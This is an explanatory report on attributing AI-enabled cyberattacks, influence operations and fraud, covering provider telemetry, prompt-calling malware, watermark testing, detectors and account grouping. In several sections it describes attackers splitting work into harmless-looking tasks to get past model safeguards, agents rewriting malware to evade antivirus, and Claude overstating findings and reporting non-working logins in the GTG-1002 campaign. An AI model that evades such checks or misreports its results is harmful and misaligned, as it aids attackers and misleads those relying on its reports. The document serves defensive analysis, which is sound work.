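# Attributing AI-enabled attacks and deciding who can act on the result

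## The questions attribution has to answer

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and, where possible, who ordered or paid for it. Police forces, intelligence agencies and security companies have done this for computer attacks for decades. Investigators now also have to ask whether an AI model was involved in the attack, and which one. The companies that run the models have become a source of evidence because they keep records of what their customers ask for.

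### Three kinds of attack

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer or network, usually to steal data, spy or do damage. AI takes over much of the work, such as finding weak points, writing malicious software (malware) and sorting stolen data. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes customers it banned. In one case, an espionage group with links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

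An influence operation tries to steer what people believe or do by deceptive or covert means, typically while hiding who is behind it. AI writes the articles and posts, and often creates the fake authors credited with them. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and used Claude to write and rewrite their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

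Fraud is deception for gain, usually money. AI lets fraudsters keep up more conversations than any human staff could. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people on a China-based studio's dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

The categories overlap. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim describes North Koreans who use AI-altered images and false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology firms. This defrauds the employer and also gives a foreign state's people access to the employer's network.

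### Five questions

"Who did it?" runs several questions together, and investigators can often answer some of them while the rest stay open. For an attack that may have involved AI there are five:

1. Did the attacker use AI?
2. Which model or service was it?
3. Which account or machine ran it?
4. Which person or group was using that account or machine?
5. Did a sponsor order or pay for the attack, and if so, who?

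Suppose someone copies a freight company's customer database. On the company's server, investigators find a script that the intruder forgot to delete. The script contains an API key, a secret code that lets software use an AI service, with the use billed to the key's owner. Beside the script is a log of instructions to a model and the model's replies. The investigators take the key and the log to the provider, the company that runs the model as a service. The provider searches its telemetry (its records of prompts, times, network addresses and payments) and finds the same exchanges, all with one model. The key belongs to a dental-software firm that had left it in public code by mistake. The requests came from a rented server.

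The investigators know that the intruder used AI, which model, and which key and server carried the traffic. They do not know who rented the server, because the customer gave a false name and paid with a gift card. They also cannot tell whether the intruder meant to sell the database or was working for a rival freight company. The provider can still cancel the key that afternoon, but a prosecutor has nobody to charge.

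Before generative AI, the Stanford scholar Lin had already distinguished, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, between the machine an attack came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. He argued that which of these an investigator should look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. AI adds further questions, which are more complicated than they first appear.

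Attribution has to establish which model an attacker used, and a service's name is weak evidence of that. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and shown its users the answers as if Kimi had written them. A criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access and passed the traffic to some other model. An investigator who finds a service's name in an attacker's files has therefore identified the service but perhaps not the model. An operation may also use more than one model. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image model for the profile pictures.

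Accounts mislead in a different way, because attackers can use stolen ones. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, using a tool that blended the traffic into that of the keys' owners. Investigators who looked only at the account would have blamed a victim. If the attacker downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own hardware, no provider has records to consult, and investigators must rely on whatever machine they can find.

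When analysts speak of a "group", they may mean only a cluster of incidents that seem to belong together, under an invented name such as Sandworm. The security analyst Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, reserves "true attribution" for naming the person, organisation or state behind the activity. A cluster is still useful without true attribution, because a defender can use it to recognise the same attacker next time.

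The sponsor is often the hardest to establish. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to LKM Company, the organiser, which ran the operation. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, which suggested paying clients, and some content fitted the interests of someone with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

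But investigators do not have to answer the five questions in order, because an institution can be easier to identify than the people who work in it. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group of hackers it called APT1. According to Lin, Mandiant could not establish the operators' real names with any certainty, but it tied the group with high confidence to a particular unit of the Chinese army. It relied on where the traffic came from, which industries the group stole from, and how closely the unit's mission and recruitment matched the group's activity.

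### Attribution, provenance and legal responsibility

Provenance is where a piece of text, code, image, audio or video came from, including which AI model made it. It can help show whether the attacker used AI and which model. An investigator who proves that Claude wrote a fake news article still does not know who asked for it, and Claude also writes many honest articles. Conversely, investigators can trace a bank transfer to a fraudster without learning which model wrote the messages.

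Legal responsibility is about who has to answer for the attack, which can differ from who carried it out. Lin gives the example of a spreadsheet that disappears from an office computer. Network records show conclusively that a supervisor's machine deleted it. If an intruder tricked her or worked through her machine, the attribution to the machine is still correct, but she bears no meaningful blame.

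In the large example, Lin stipulates every fact. A Chinese citizen in Greece attacks a US defence computer in San Francisco through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. He belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible, and further forensic work would not settle the question, because all the facts are already known.

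Lin uses a scale from the policy scholar Jason Healey, which runs from states that prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, through those that tolerate, encourage or direct it, to those that carry it out themselves. When Lin wrote in 2016, states had not agreed where on this scale responsibility begins. It therefore helps to limit the fifth question to whether somebody ordered or paid for the attack, which is a matter of fact even if the evidence is poor. Whether a state must answer for an attack it merely tolerated depends on law and politics.

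### Attribution as a process

Much of the thinking about how to attribute attacks goes back to *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014). Investigators were already attributing attacks regularly when it was published, and their results came in degrees. Even when nobody can name the attacker, a case may still yield the method, the likely purpose and a shorter list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan described three common assumptions as intuitive and not wrong, but insufficient: that the design of the internet makes attribution nearly impossible unless it is technically redesigned, that each case is either solved or not, and that evidence needs no interpretation once somebody has found it.

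They described attribution as a process on three layers rather than a yes-or-no problem. On the tactical layer, technical staff work out how the attack happened, including how the intruder got in, what code ran, and which servers controlled it. On the operational layer, analysts ask what the attack was. They combine the technical findings with other information, such as the preparation the attack required or the political situation at the time, to form competing hypotheses about the attacker's profile. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and leaders ask who is responsible and why, test the hypotheses for weak assumptions, and consider a response. Work can start on any layer. An official may receive an intelligence tip before a technician has noticed anything wrong, and analysts may revisit their hypotheses when a new technical detail emerges.

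Uncertainty usually grows as the questions move from how an attack was carried out to why. The files left on a server may be enough to establish how an intruder got in, but a motive has to be inferred. Crime is a partial exception, since a wish for money is easier to recognise than a political aim. Adding other kinds of source, which Rid and Buchanan call widening the aperture, helps where more technical detail does not. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government and university networks that came to light in 1998. FBI investigators had the forensic data but were at first overwhelmed. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The combined evidence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions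 to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

Attribution also depends on how much people care about finding the attacker. Rid and Buchanan sum this up as "attribution is what states make of it." Serious damage attracts money, time and skilled people, while a company may never investigate an intrusion that did no obvious harm. An attack may therefore go unattributed because little or no effort went into investigating it.

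Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, supports Rid and Buchanan's optimism about attribution. The work remains tedious, but states have become better at it, and much of the significant activity is now attributed to a named actor. However, Rid and Buchanan drew almost all their examples from published company reports, and companies seldom publish the cases they failed to solve. They also concede that the most convincing evidence generally came from an attacker's mistake or failure to anticipate forensic analysis.

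AI has weakened some of the clues that Rid and Buchanan relied on. Their tactical layer includes language errors, working hours and coding habits, but CSIS points out that AI can make code look alike, remove linguistic traces and spread activity around the clock. Rid and Buchanan also used an attack's difficulty to narrow the suspects. They reasoned that few governments, and no private group, could have built and tested Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal of who is behind an operation, because it has seen a hacktivist, criminal crews and a state espionage group run similar campaigns against many victims at once. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that high-risk actors stood out for how they orchestrated their operations and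 no longer for their technical skill. Both findings concern people one provider caught, so they may not hold for attackers who avoid such services.

AI providers' telemetry is a source of evidence that nobody had in 2014. Rid and Buchanan thought that only states could gather enough evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. An AI provider can now sometimes watch an influence operation while its organisers are still choosing targets and drafting posts. Anthropic loses sight of such operations once they go live, and depends on outside researchers and other companies for the rest.

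### Who can act on the answer

A responder is any body that can do something about an attack once it has an attribution. Few responders need all five answers, and many do not need to know that AI was involved at all. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, told other AI developers how the studio was using their models, and gave Apple and Google the identities under which the apps were on sale. Each could act on its own part. How sure a responder must be also varies, up to proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. The main responders, with the answers they need, are these:

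- A provider can close accounts, cancel keys and adjust its safeguards, for which it needs to know which model and which account or key the attacker used.
- A platform, such as a social network or an app store, can remove posts, accounts and apps once it knows which accounts belong to the operation, whether or not AI wrote the material.
- A bank can stop a payment or freeze funds if it knows which bank account is sending or receiving the money.
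- A telephone carrier can block a number or help trace a call, and needs to know which number or line the caller used.
- A regulator can fine a company or order it to change its conduct, so it needs the name of the company, and under a rule about AI it also needs to know whether the company used AI and sometimes which model.
- A police force can seize equipment and make arrests; an account or machine is enough to start asking for records, but an arrest requires a person.
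- A court can convict, award damages or order a company to hand over evidence, and for a judgment it needs an identified person or organisation, as well as proof of sponsorship if the case is against whoever paid.
- A government can accuse another state in public, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, and needs to know the person or group to sanction individuals and the sponsor to hold a state to account.

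## Establishing that AI was used and which model it was

The strength of the evidence that an attacker used AI depends mostly on who could see the attacker's exchange with the model. The provider has a record of the exchange, and a victim may find part of it on a compromised machine. Often only the output survives, such as a script, an email or a voice on the phone, and the investigator has to infer from it how the attacker made it.

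### Provider records, recovered prompts and coding style

A provider's telemetry is the best evidence because it contains the prompts and answers and shows which model produced them. Sometimes it connects the model's use directly to an attack. The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's regular report on the misuse of AI, describes an unidentified actor who used Google's Gemini models to look for certain email addresses and login details, and shortly afterwards sent deceptive messages to all of those accounts. But prompts alone don't show that an attack took place. Google also saw people from Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia use Gemini for political propaganda, and it had not found the resulting text in circulation.

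Prompts that investigators recover from a victim's machine are nearly as good. Some malware calls a model while it runs, and it usually carries its prompts. The clearest case is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found in emails that posed as messages from a ministry. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the state agency above CERT-UA, reports that the program gathered system information and office documents and sent them out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains that the program contained plain-English prompts requesting the commands for this, rather than the commands themselves. It sent the prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, and ran whatever came back without checking.

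Anyone with a copy of LAMEHUG can therefore read the model's name and the exact instructions. It is less certain who was behind it. CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with moderate confidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, lists APT28 as a user of LAMEHUG without that qualifier. Google does too, and may have its own evidence.

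PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, contained an API key and a prompt for Gemini to rewrite the malware's code to evade antivirus software. The malware also saved Gemini's replies to a log file. Its developers had switched off the function that would have installed the new code, and Google judged that the program was still in testing and could not yet break into anything. Google could not identify who had written it.

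A model's name in the code can still leave doubt about which model answered. PROMPTFLUX asked for "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", an alias for the newest stable release, so the exact version depends on when the malware ran. The operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that also uses Gemini, can replace its API keys remotely, so the key in a captured copy may not be the one they used against a given victim. Malware may also use several models. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before taking its next step.

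Researchers can also search for embedded keys and prompts. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from the security company SentinelLABS, describes a search of large file collections for the patterns of AI companies' keys and for typical prompt structures. The search found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind. The key search turned up more than 7,000 files, but Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key by accident.

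A malicious program that calls a model doesn't prove that an attack took place. A researcher at the security company ESET believed he had found the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for payment) in the wild. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, it was a prototype from New York University. The program did use AI, but it had not been used in an attack.

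When no prompt survives, analysts look for signs of AI in the style of the code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that criminals had planned to use against many victims at once. It exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The script had many teaching-style comments, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI both to find the flaw and to write the script. It did not think the model was Gemini, and it did not name another.

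Some of these clues are stronger than others. Many careful programmers write help menus, but few would make up an official-looking severity score for their own attack tool. The clues are also better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw. As evidence that AI found it, Google pointed to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about trust in the program's logic. Language models are good at spotting such flaws and automated scanners tend to miss them, but a skilled human can spot them too.

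Mistakes and oddities in code are better evidence of AI use than neatness. CANFAIL, malware that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, had comments explaining that certain blocks of code served no purpose, which looks like a model's answer to a request for filler. CSIS notes that the ransomware variants FunkLocker and RALord share encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Those flaws point to a product, but perhaps not to the model behind it. Xanthorox, another criminal service, claimed to have its own model but ran on commercial ones.

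Style will probably become weaker evidence that an attacker used AI. AI now writes much ordinary software, so an attacker who copies someone else's program may copy a model's style without having used AI.

### How strong the published evidence is

The security writer Daniel Miessler has collected the public reports and graded them. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI. By 17 November 2026 his site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks since January 2023, in three grades:

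- Confirmed (146 incidents): the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model.
- Strong (110): a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or rests on the attacker's own word.

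Miessler's site grades each case by the evidence, not the kind of attack. In 2024 fraudsters tried to imitate the voices of the chief executives of LastPass, Wiz and Ferrari. The site rates the LastPass case confirmed, the Wiz case strong and the Ferrari case suspected.

The reports name a model in 119 of the 289 incidents. In the other 170, they state that the attacker used AI, or may have, without identifying the model.

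"Confirmed" also implies stronger evidence than the site often has. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 incidents and only an incident database entry for another 31. When the only publisher is a provider describing its own telemetry, nobody outside the company can check the claim. The grade then depends on trusting one source, which is still reasonable because the provider is best placed to know.

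The yearly totals rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 reports from 2024, but in 79 of the 177 from 2026. Attackers surely use AI more than they did, but the site counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from companies looking harder and publishing more. Miessler says he has missed some incidents and got others wrong.

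### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A much larger figure circulated in 2025. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan business school and the company Safe Security, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%) to criminals who used AI.

They reached the figure of 2,272 by listing ransomware groups that they believed used AI and then counting every attack they recorded for those groups. The figure is exactly the sum for eight groups, from 815 attacks by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec. The count does not show that AI played a part in any of these attacks.

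The evidence about the groups was also poor. For Akira, which had 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose title is a warning that Akira was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. FunkSec is the best supported of the eight groups, since the security company Check Point had reported on its use of AI and Miessler's site rates that case strong, but its 74 attacks are under 3% of the total. Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

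Security researchers objected. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins laughed at the methods. MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Critics also saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the work.

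Analysts can easily make the same mistake on a smaller scale. An analyst who knows that a group used a chatbot to polish its emails in March may describe its June break-in as an AI attack. A finding of AI use in an incident needs evidence from that incident.

### Signed credentials

Some AI companies mark what their models produce, which can help an investigator who has only a picture, a recording or a text. One way is to attach a signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for such records under the name Content Credentials.

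When a model makes an image, the company's software writes a list of statements about it, such as that an AI system generated it, which tool was used, and when. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the statements and the hash together with the company's private key. Anyone can later recompute the hash, check the signature against the company's public certificate, and see whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record that refers back to the old one, so a file can carry its history.

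A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record's statements are true. Their reliability depends on the signer, which is normally a software company or a camera maker, not the person who typed the prompt. The record is usually stored as separate data inside the file, and many websites remove that data when a user uploads a picture.

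### Watermarks and how to test for one

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying that removes attached metadata. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method for text. Google uses a related method, SynthID, in Gemini.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually has several reasonable choices for each one. Before each choice, watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but over a long passage the model picks more green tokens than it would by chance.

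To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts. Let T be the number of tokens, γ the fraction of the vocabulary that is green at each step, and g the number of green tokens in the text. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will hit green about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

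z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose the checker counts 90 green tokens in a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25. The count expected by chance is 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √37.5, or about 6.12. So z = (90 − 50) / 6.12, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion passages of this length without the watermark would have 90 or more green tokens.

The test is much weaker on short texts. With 20 tokens and the same share of green, the count is 9 instead of the 5 expected by chance, and z is only about 2.1. Unmarked text reaches that count roughly once in 25 tries, so the test is of little use on a short social media post. The watermark is also faint where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or in much computer code. The formula assumes that each token is independent of the others, so a checker should count a repeated passage only once.

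A positive result also helps identify the model, because the pattern belongs to a particular key, which normally belongs to one provider. But an investigator usually needs that provider to run the test or offer a tool for it.

People can remove signed records and watermarks, and can sometimes forge them. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a human made the item. Finding a mark is good evidence, but because it could be forged, an investigator should look for corroborating evidence before attributing the item to a provider's model.

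### Text detectors and the base-rate problem

Investigators can check unmarked text with classifiers, programs that learn from many examples of human and AI writing and then score new text. Some also measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. A classifier's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust a single flag, because that also depends on how common AI writing is in the text being checked.

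Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and an investigator runs it on 10,000 messages, of which 2% are AI-written. The detector flags 190 of the 200 AI-written messages and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about 66% of its flags are right. If half of the messages were AI-written, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The 1% is an average over whatever texts the maker tested. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English test, and on average the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-written. Newer detectors do better, but the problem still matters for investigations of foreign operations, where many people write in a second language. If the false-alarm rate among the 9,800 human messages were 5%, only 28% of the flags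 would be right.

Even a correct flag may not help much in identifying attackers, because more than a billion people use AI, many of them for ordinary letters and posts. Flags are better used to choose which messages to examine first.

### Naming the model from its output

Several research teams have also tried to identify which model produced a given item, and they have done very well in laboratory tests.

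In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a C program. With five candidates (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3), it was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

Prose gives similar results. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) identified which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had produced a text with 97.1% accuracy. The differences are largely in word choice. They persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, which matters because an attacker may well alter text in one of these ways.

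In *Attacker Attribution of Audio Deepfakes* (2022), Müller, Dieckmann and Williams trained a classifier to identify which system had generated a piece of faked speech, and it reached 97.1% accuracy. The "attackers" in the title are the speech-generating systems. The classifier had no information about who was using them.

All these figures come from closed tests, in which the right answer was always among the candidates. In a real case it may not be, because the attacker may have used a model that came out last month or an open-weight model that somebody has retrained. A classifier that can only choose among five models will attribute a sixth model's text to one of the five, possibly with a high score. A model trained on another model's answers may also pick up some of its traits, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one campaign that sent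 Gemini over 100,000 prompts, apparently to train another model on the answers.

The remedy is to let the classifier return "none of these". Klein, Tak and Khoury tested this for speech in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (2025). With the threshold set to accept 95% of clips from known systems, their best version misclassified 8.3% of clips from unknown systems as coming from known ones. This is a good result, but it comes from a research dataset, and a short clip from a bad phone line is harder to classify.

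An investigator who reports a match should say which models were among the candidates and whether the method could have found that none of them matched. The investigator can defend a finding of "closest to Claude among five models tested" but needs more evidence, ideally a matching record at the provider, to claim that Claude wrote it.

### What the law now requires

Two laws have recently made some of these marks compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as that is technically feasible. Those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already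 on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after legislators postponed it from January. It applies to companies whose publicly available generators have more than a million monthly users. The images, video and audio these generators produce must carry a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer the public a free tool that reads the disclosure. Large online platforms must start showing such data to users on 1 January 2027.

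Where it applies, California's law is more useful to investigators than the EU's because it requires the name and version of the AI system, while the EU requires only a sign that the content is artificial. But California's law does not cover text, which excludes most phishing emails and fake articles. Neither law will make criminals mark their content, so investigators will mostly find marks when attackers use mainstream services and do not remove them.

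California's free tool must also withhold any personal data it finds in the mark. Even without that rule, evidence that an attacker used AI would identify the tool but not the person using it. HONESTCUE, for example, is another malware family that sends its prompts to Gemini. Google knows which model it calls and has read the prompt, but cannot connect the malware to any group it tracks. Many attackers share the same tools. Miessler also tracks open-source programs that let a model carry out hacking tasks, and 26 different groups have used 14 of them in real attacks. Attackers may also be using someone else's access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports on intruders who run AI at the expense of the companies they have hijacked. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that some services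 do not require an account, so there may be no customer name to find.

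## From the model to an account and a person

When a provider finds an attack in its telemetry, it starts with an account or an API key. That doesn't by itself identify a person, because an attacker may run dozens of accounts and a dozen unconnected people may share one. Investigators have to rely on the information the customer provided to get access and whatever the customer unintentionally revealed while using the service.

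### What a provider can see

The records start at sign-up, with an email address and usually a phone number and a payment method. Attackers often give false details. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a researcher who was using Claude to plan bird-flu experiments from a country where the company offers no service. The researcher had signed up with an address from a privacy-focused email provider, under an automatically generated username, and connected through a rented server in the United States. These details showed that the researcher was hiding their identity but did not reveal it.

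Each session adds a network address and a time. A virtual private network (VPN) or a rented server replaces the user's address with its own. Times are harder to disguise over several months, and they can show a working day, a weekend or a public holiday. Agents make these patterns harder to read because they may keep sending requests while their owner sleeps. One group had thirteen agents collecting documents on a fixed schedule. To work out a person's working hours, an investigator has to pick out the times when somebody typed something.

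Prompts usually reveal the most about the user. They show the user's language, targets and level of skill, and people paste internal documents and working passwords into them. One user in a group compiling dossiers on religious leaders across Asia disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Stored instructions are often even better evidence. An agent needs notes to resume a long job, so attackers save target lists, stolen login details and standing orders between sessions. These notes are more likely to contain the plan than a single prompt, which may look like an ordinary programming request. Several of the weapons developers Anthropic banned split up their work so that their prompts would look ordinary. The notes also tend to stay the same between sessions, which helps investigators match accounts.

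If an agent carries out the intrusion itself, the provider may also see the agent's commands and what the victim's network sent back. But the model's account can be wrong. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (for "Generative Threat Group", its label for the actors it tracks), Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work. Investigators therefore need to check with the victim when a log shows the model reporting a successful break-in.

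A provider cannot see what attackers do outside its service, including what they do with another company's model. Anthropic watched a group in northern Yemen use Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. It inferred that a test launch had failed from the group's return within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Under a zero-retention arrangement, the service does not store prompts or answers. One platform for life-science researchers used such a service to hide the content of its requests.

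### Grouping accounts and naming people

Attackers expect to lose accounts, so they keep spares. An Iranian split the work of building malware and phishing pages across free Claude accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Providers group such accounts by their shared features.

Anthropic described its methods in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* lists shared payment methods and synchronized traffic across many accounts among the signs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that, in MiniMax's case, investigators also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the traffic switched to it within 24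 hours.

A trait shared by two accounts is stronger evidence of a link when few unrelated accounts have it. Suppose a provider with a million customers is investigating one account. Its VPN address also appears on 4,000 others, so that match is almost useless. Its payment card appears on six others. Nine others contain the same long instruction file, down to a spelling mistake, and five of those nine also share the card. The investigator can quite safely group those five with the first account. The other five share only the card or only the file and need more work, since a card may be stolen and people pass instruction files around.

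Shared infrastructure can be especially misleading because attackers buy it from the same sellers. Alibaba, another of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of training on Claude's answers, used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst who attributed all the accounts to one actor would have treated three competitors as one.

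Anthropic's grouping is sometimes open to question. Anthropic describes three Chinese surveillance operations as one case, though one was run by a municipal police analyst, one by someone from a police academy and one by a local state security bureau. Two of them used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which is weak evidence of a link because anyone can subscribe to one. The better evidence is that all three monitored dissidents and petitioners and used the vocabulary of China's security services. That suggests they shared a mission, though they may have had different bosses.

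Investigators mostly learn attackers' names because the attackers are careless. Anthropic tied accounts to Moonshot because metadata, the technical details sent with each request, matched the public profiles of senior staff. A French-speaking criminal using the name "frkoo" exposed a server's address and the access codes of several Telegram bots, and registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic published only frkoo's aliases, but police could take leads like these to the server company, Telegram and the domain registrar.

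Users' claims about themselves call for more caution, because users may lie to get an answer. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies. Another user posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting a proposal. Anthropic believes the proposal was a Chinese manufacturer's and was meant for the Chinese navy. A detail is more believable if the user mentions it in passing and it doesn't help get the request past the model's safeguards.

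Investigators judge separately whether accounts belong to the same actor and who that actor works for, and they can be more confident in one judgement than the other. In another Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

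The best-known attribution by an AI provider is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025). In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, which can write code and run commands. Over ten days, it mapped the activity and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they had broken into a handful of these.

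An operator entered a target into a framework the group had built. The framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's network, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. A person then decided whether to go ahead. People also approved the use of stolen logins and chose what data to take.

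Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation. The estimate presumably excludes the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part. Because Claude did so much of the tactical work, people left fewer traces of their own to use for attribution. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six important human decisions in each campaign.

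The full report attributed all this to "a Chinese state-sponsored group" and did not explain how Anthropic knew. Klein gave some of the evidence to CyberScoop:

- The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- The targets closely fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday.

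He said there was more that he could not divulge.

The working hours are the weakest of these clues, as CyberScoop also noted. A nine-to-six day can suggest a time zone, and a holiday can narrow it to a country, but private contractors in China take the same days off as ministries. The choice of targets points more towards a state, although criminals and commercial spies also want data from technology companies and banks. The overlap with earlier groups could settle the attribution if it is specific enough, but outsiders cannot judge that because Anthropic has not said which groups, servers or habits it means.

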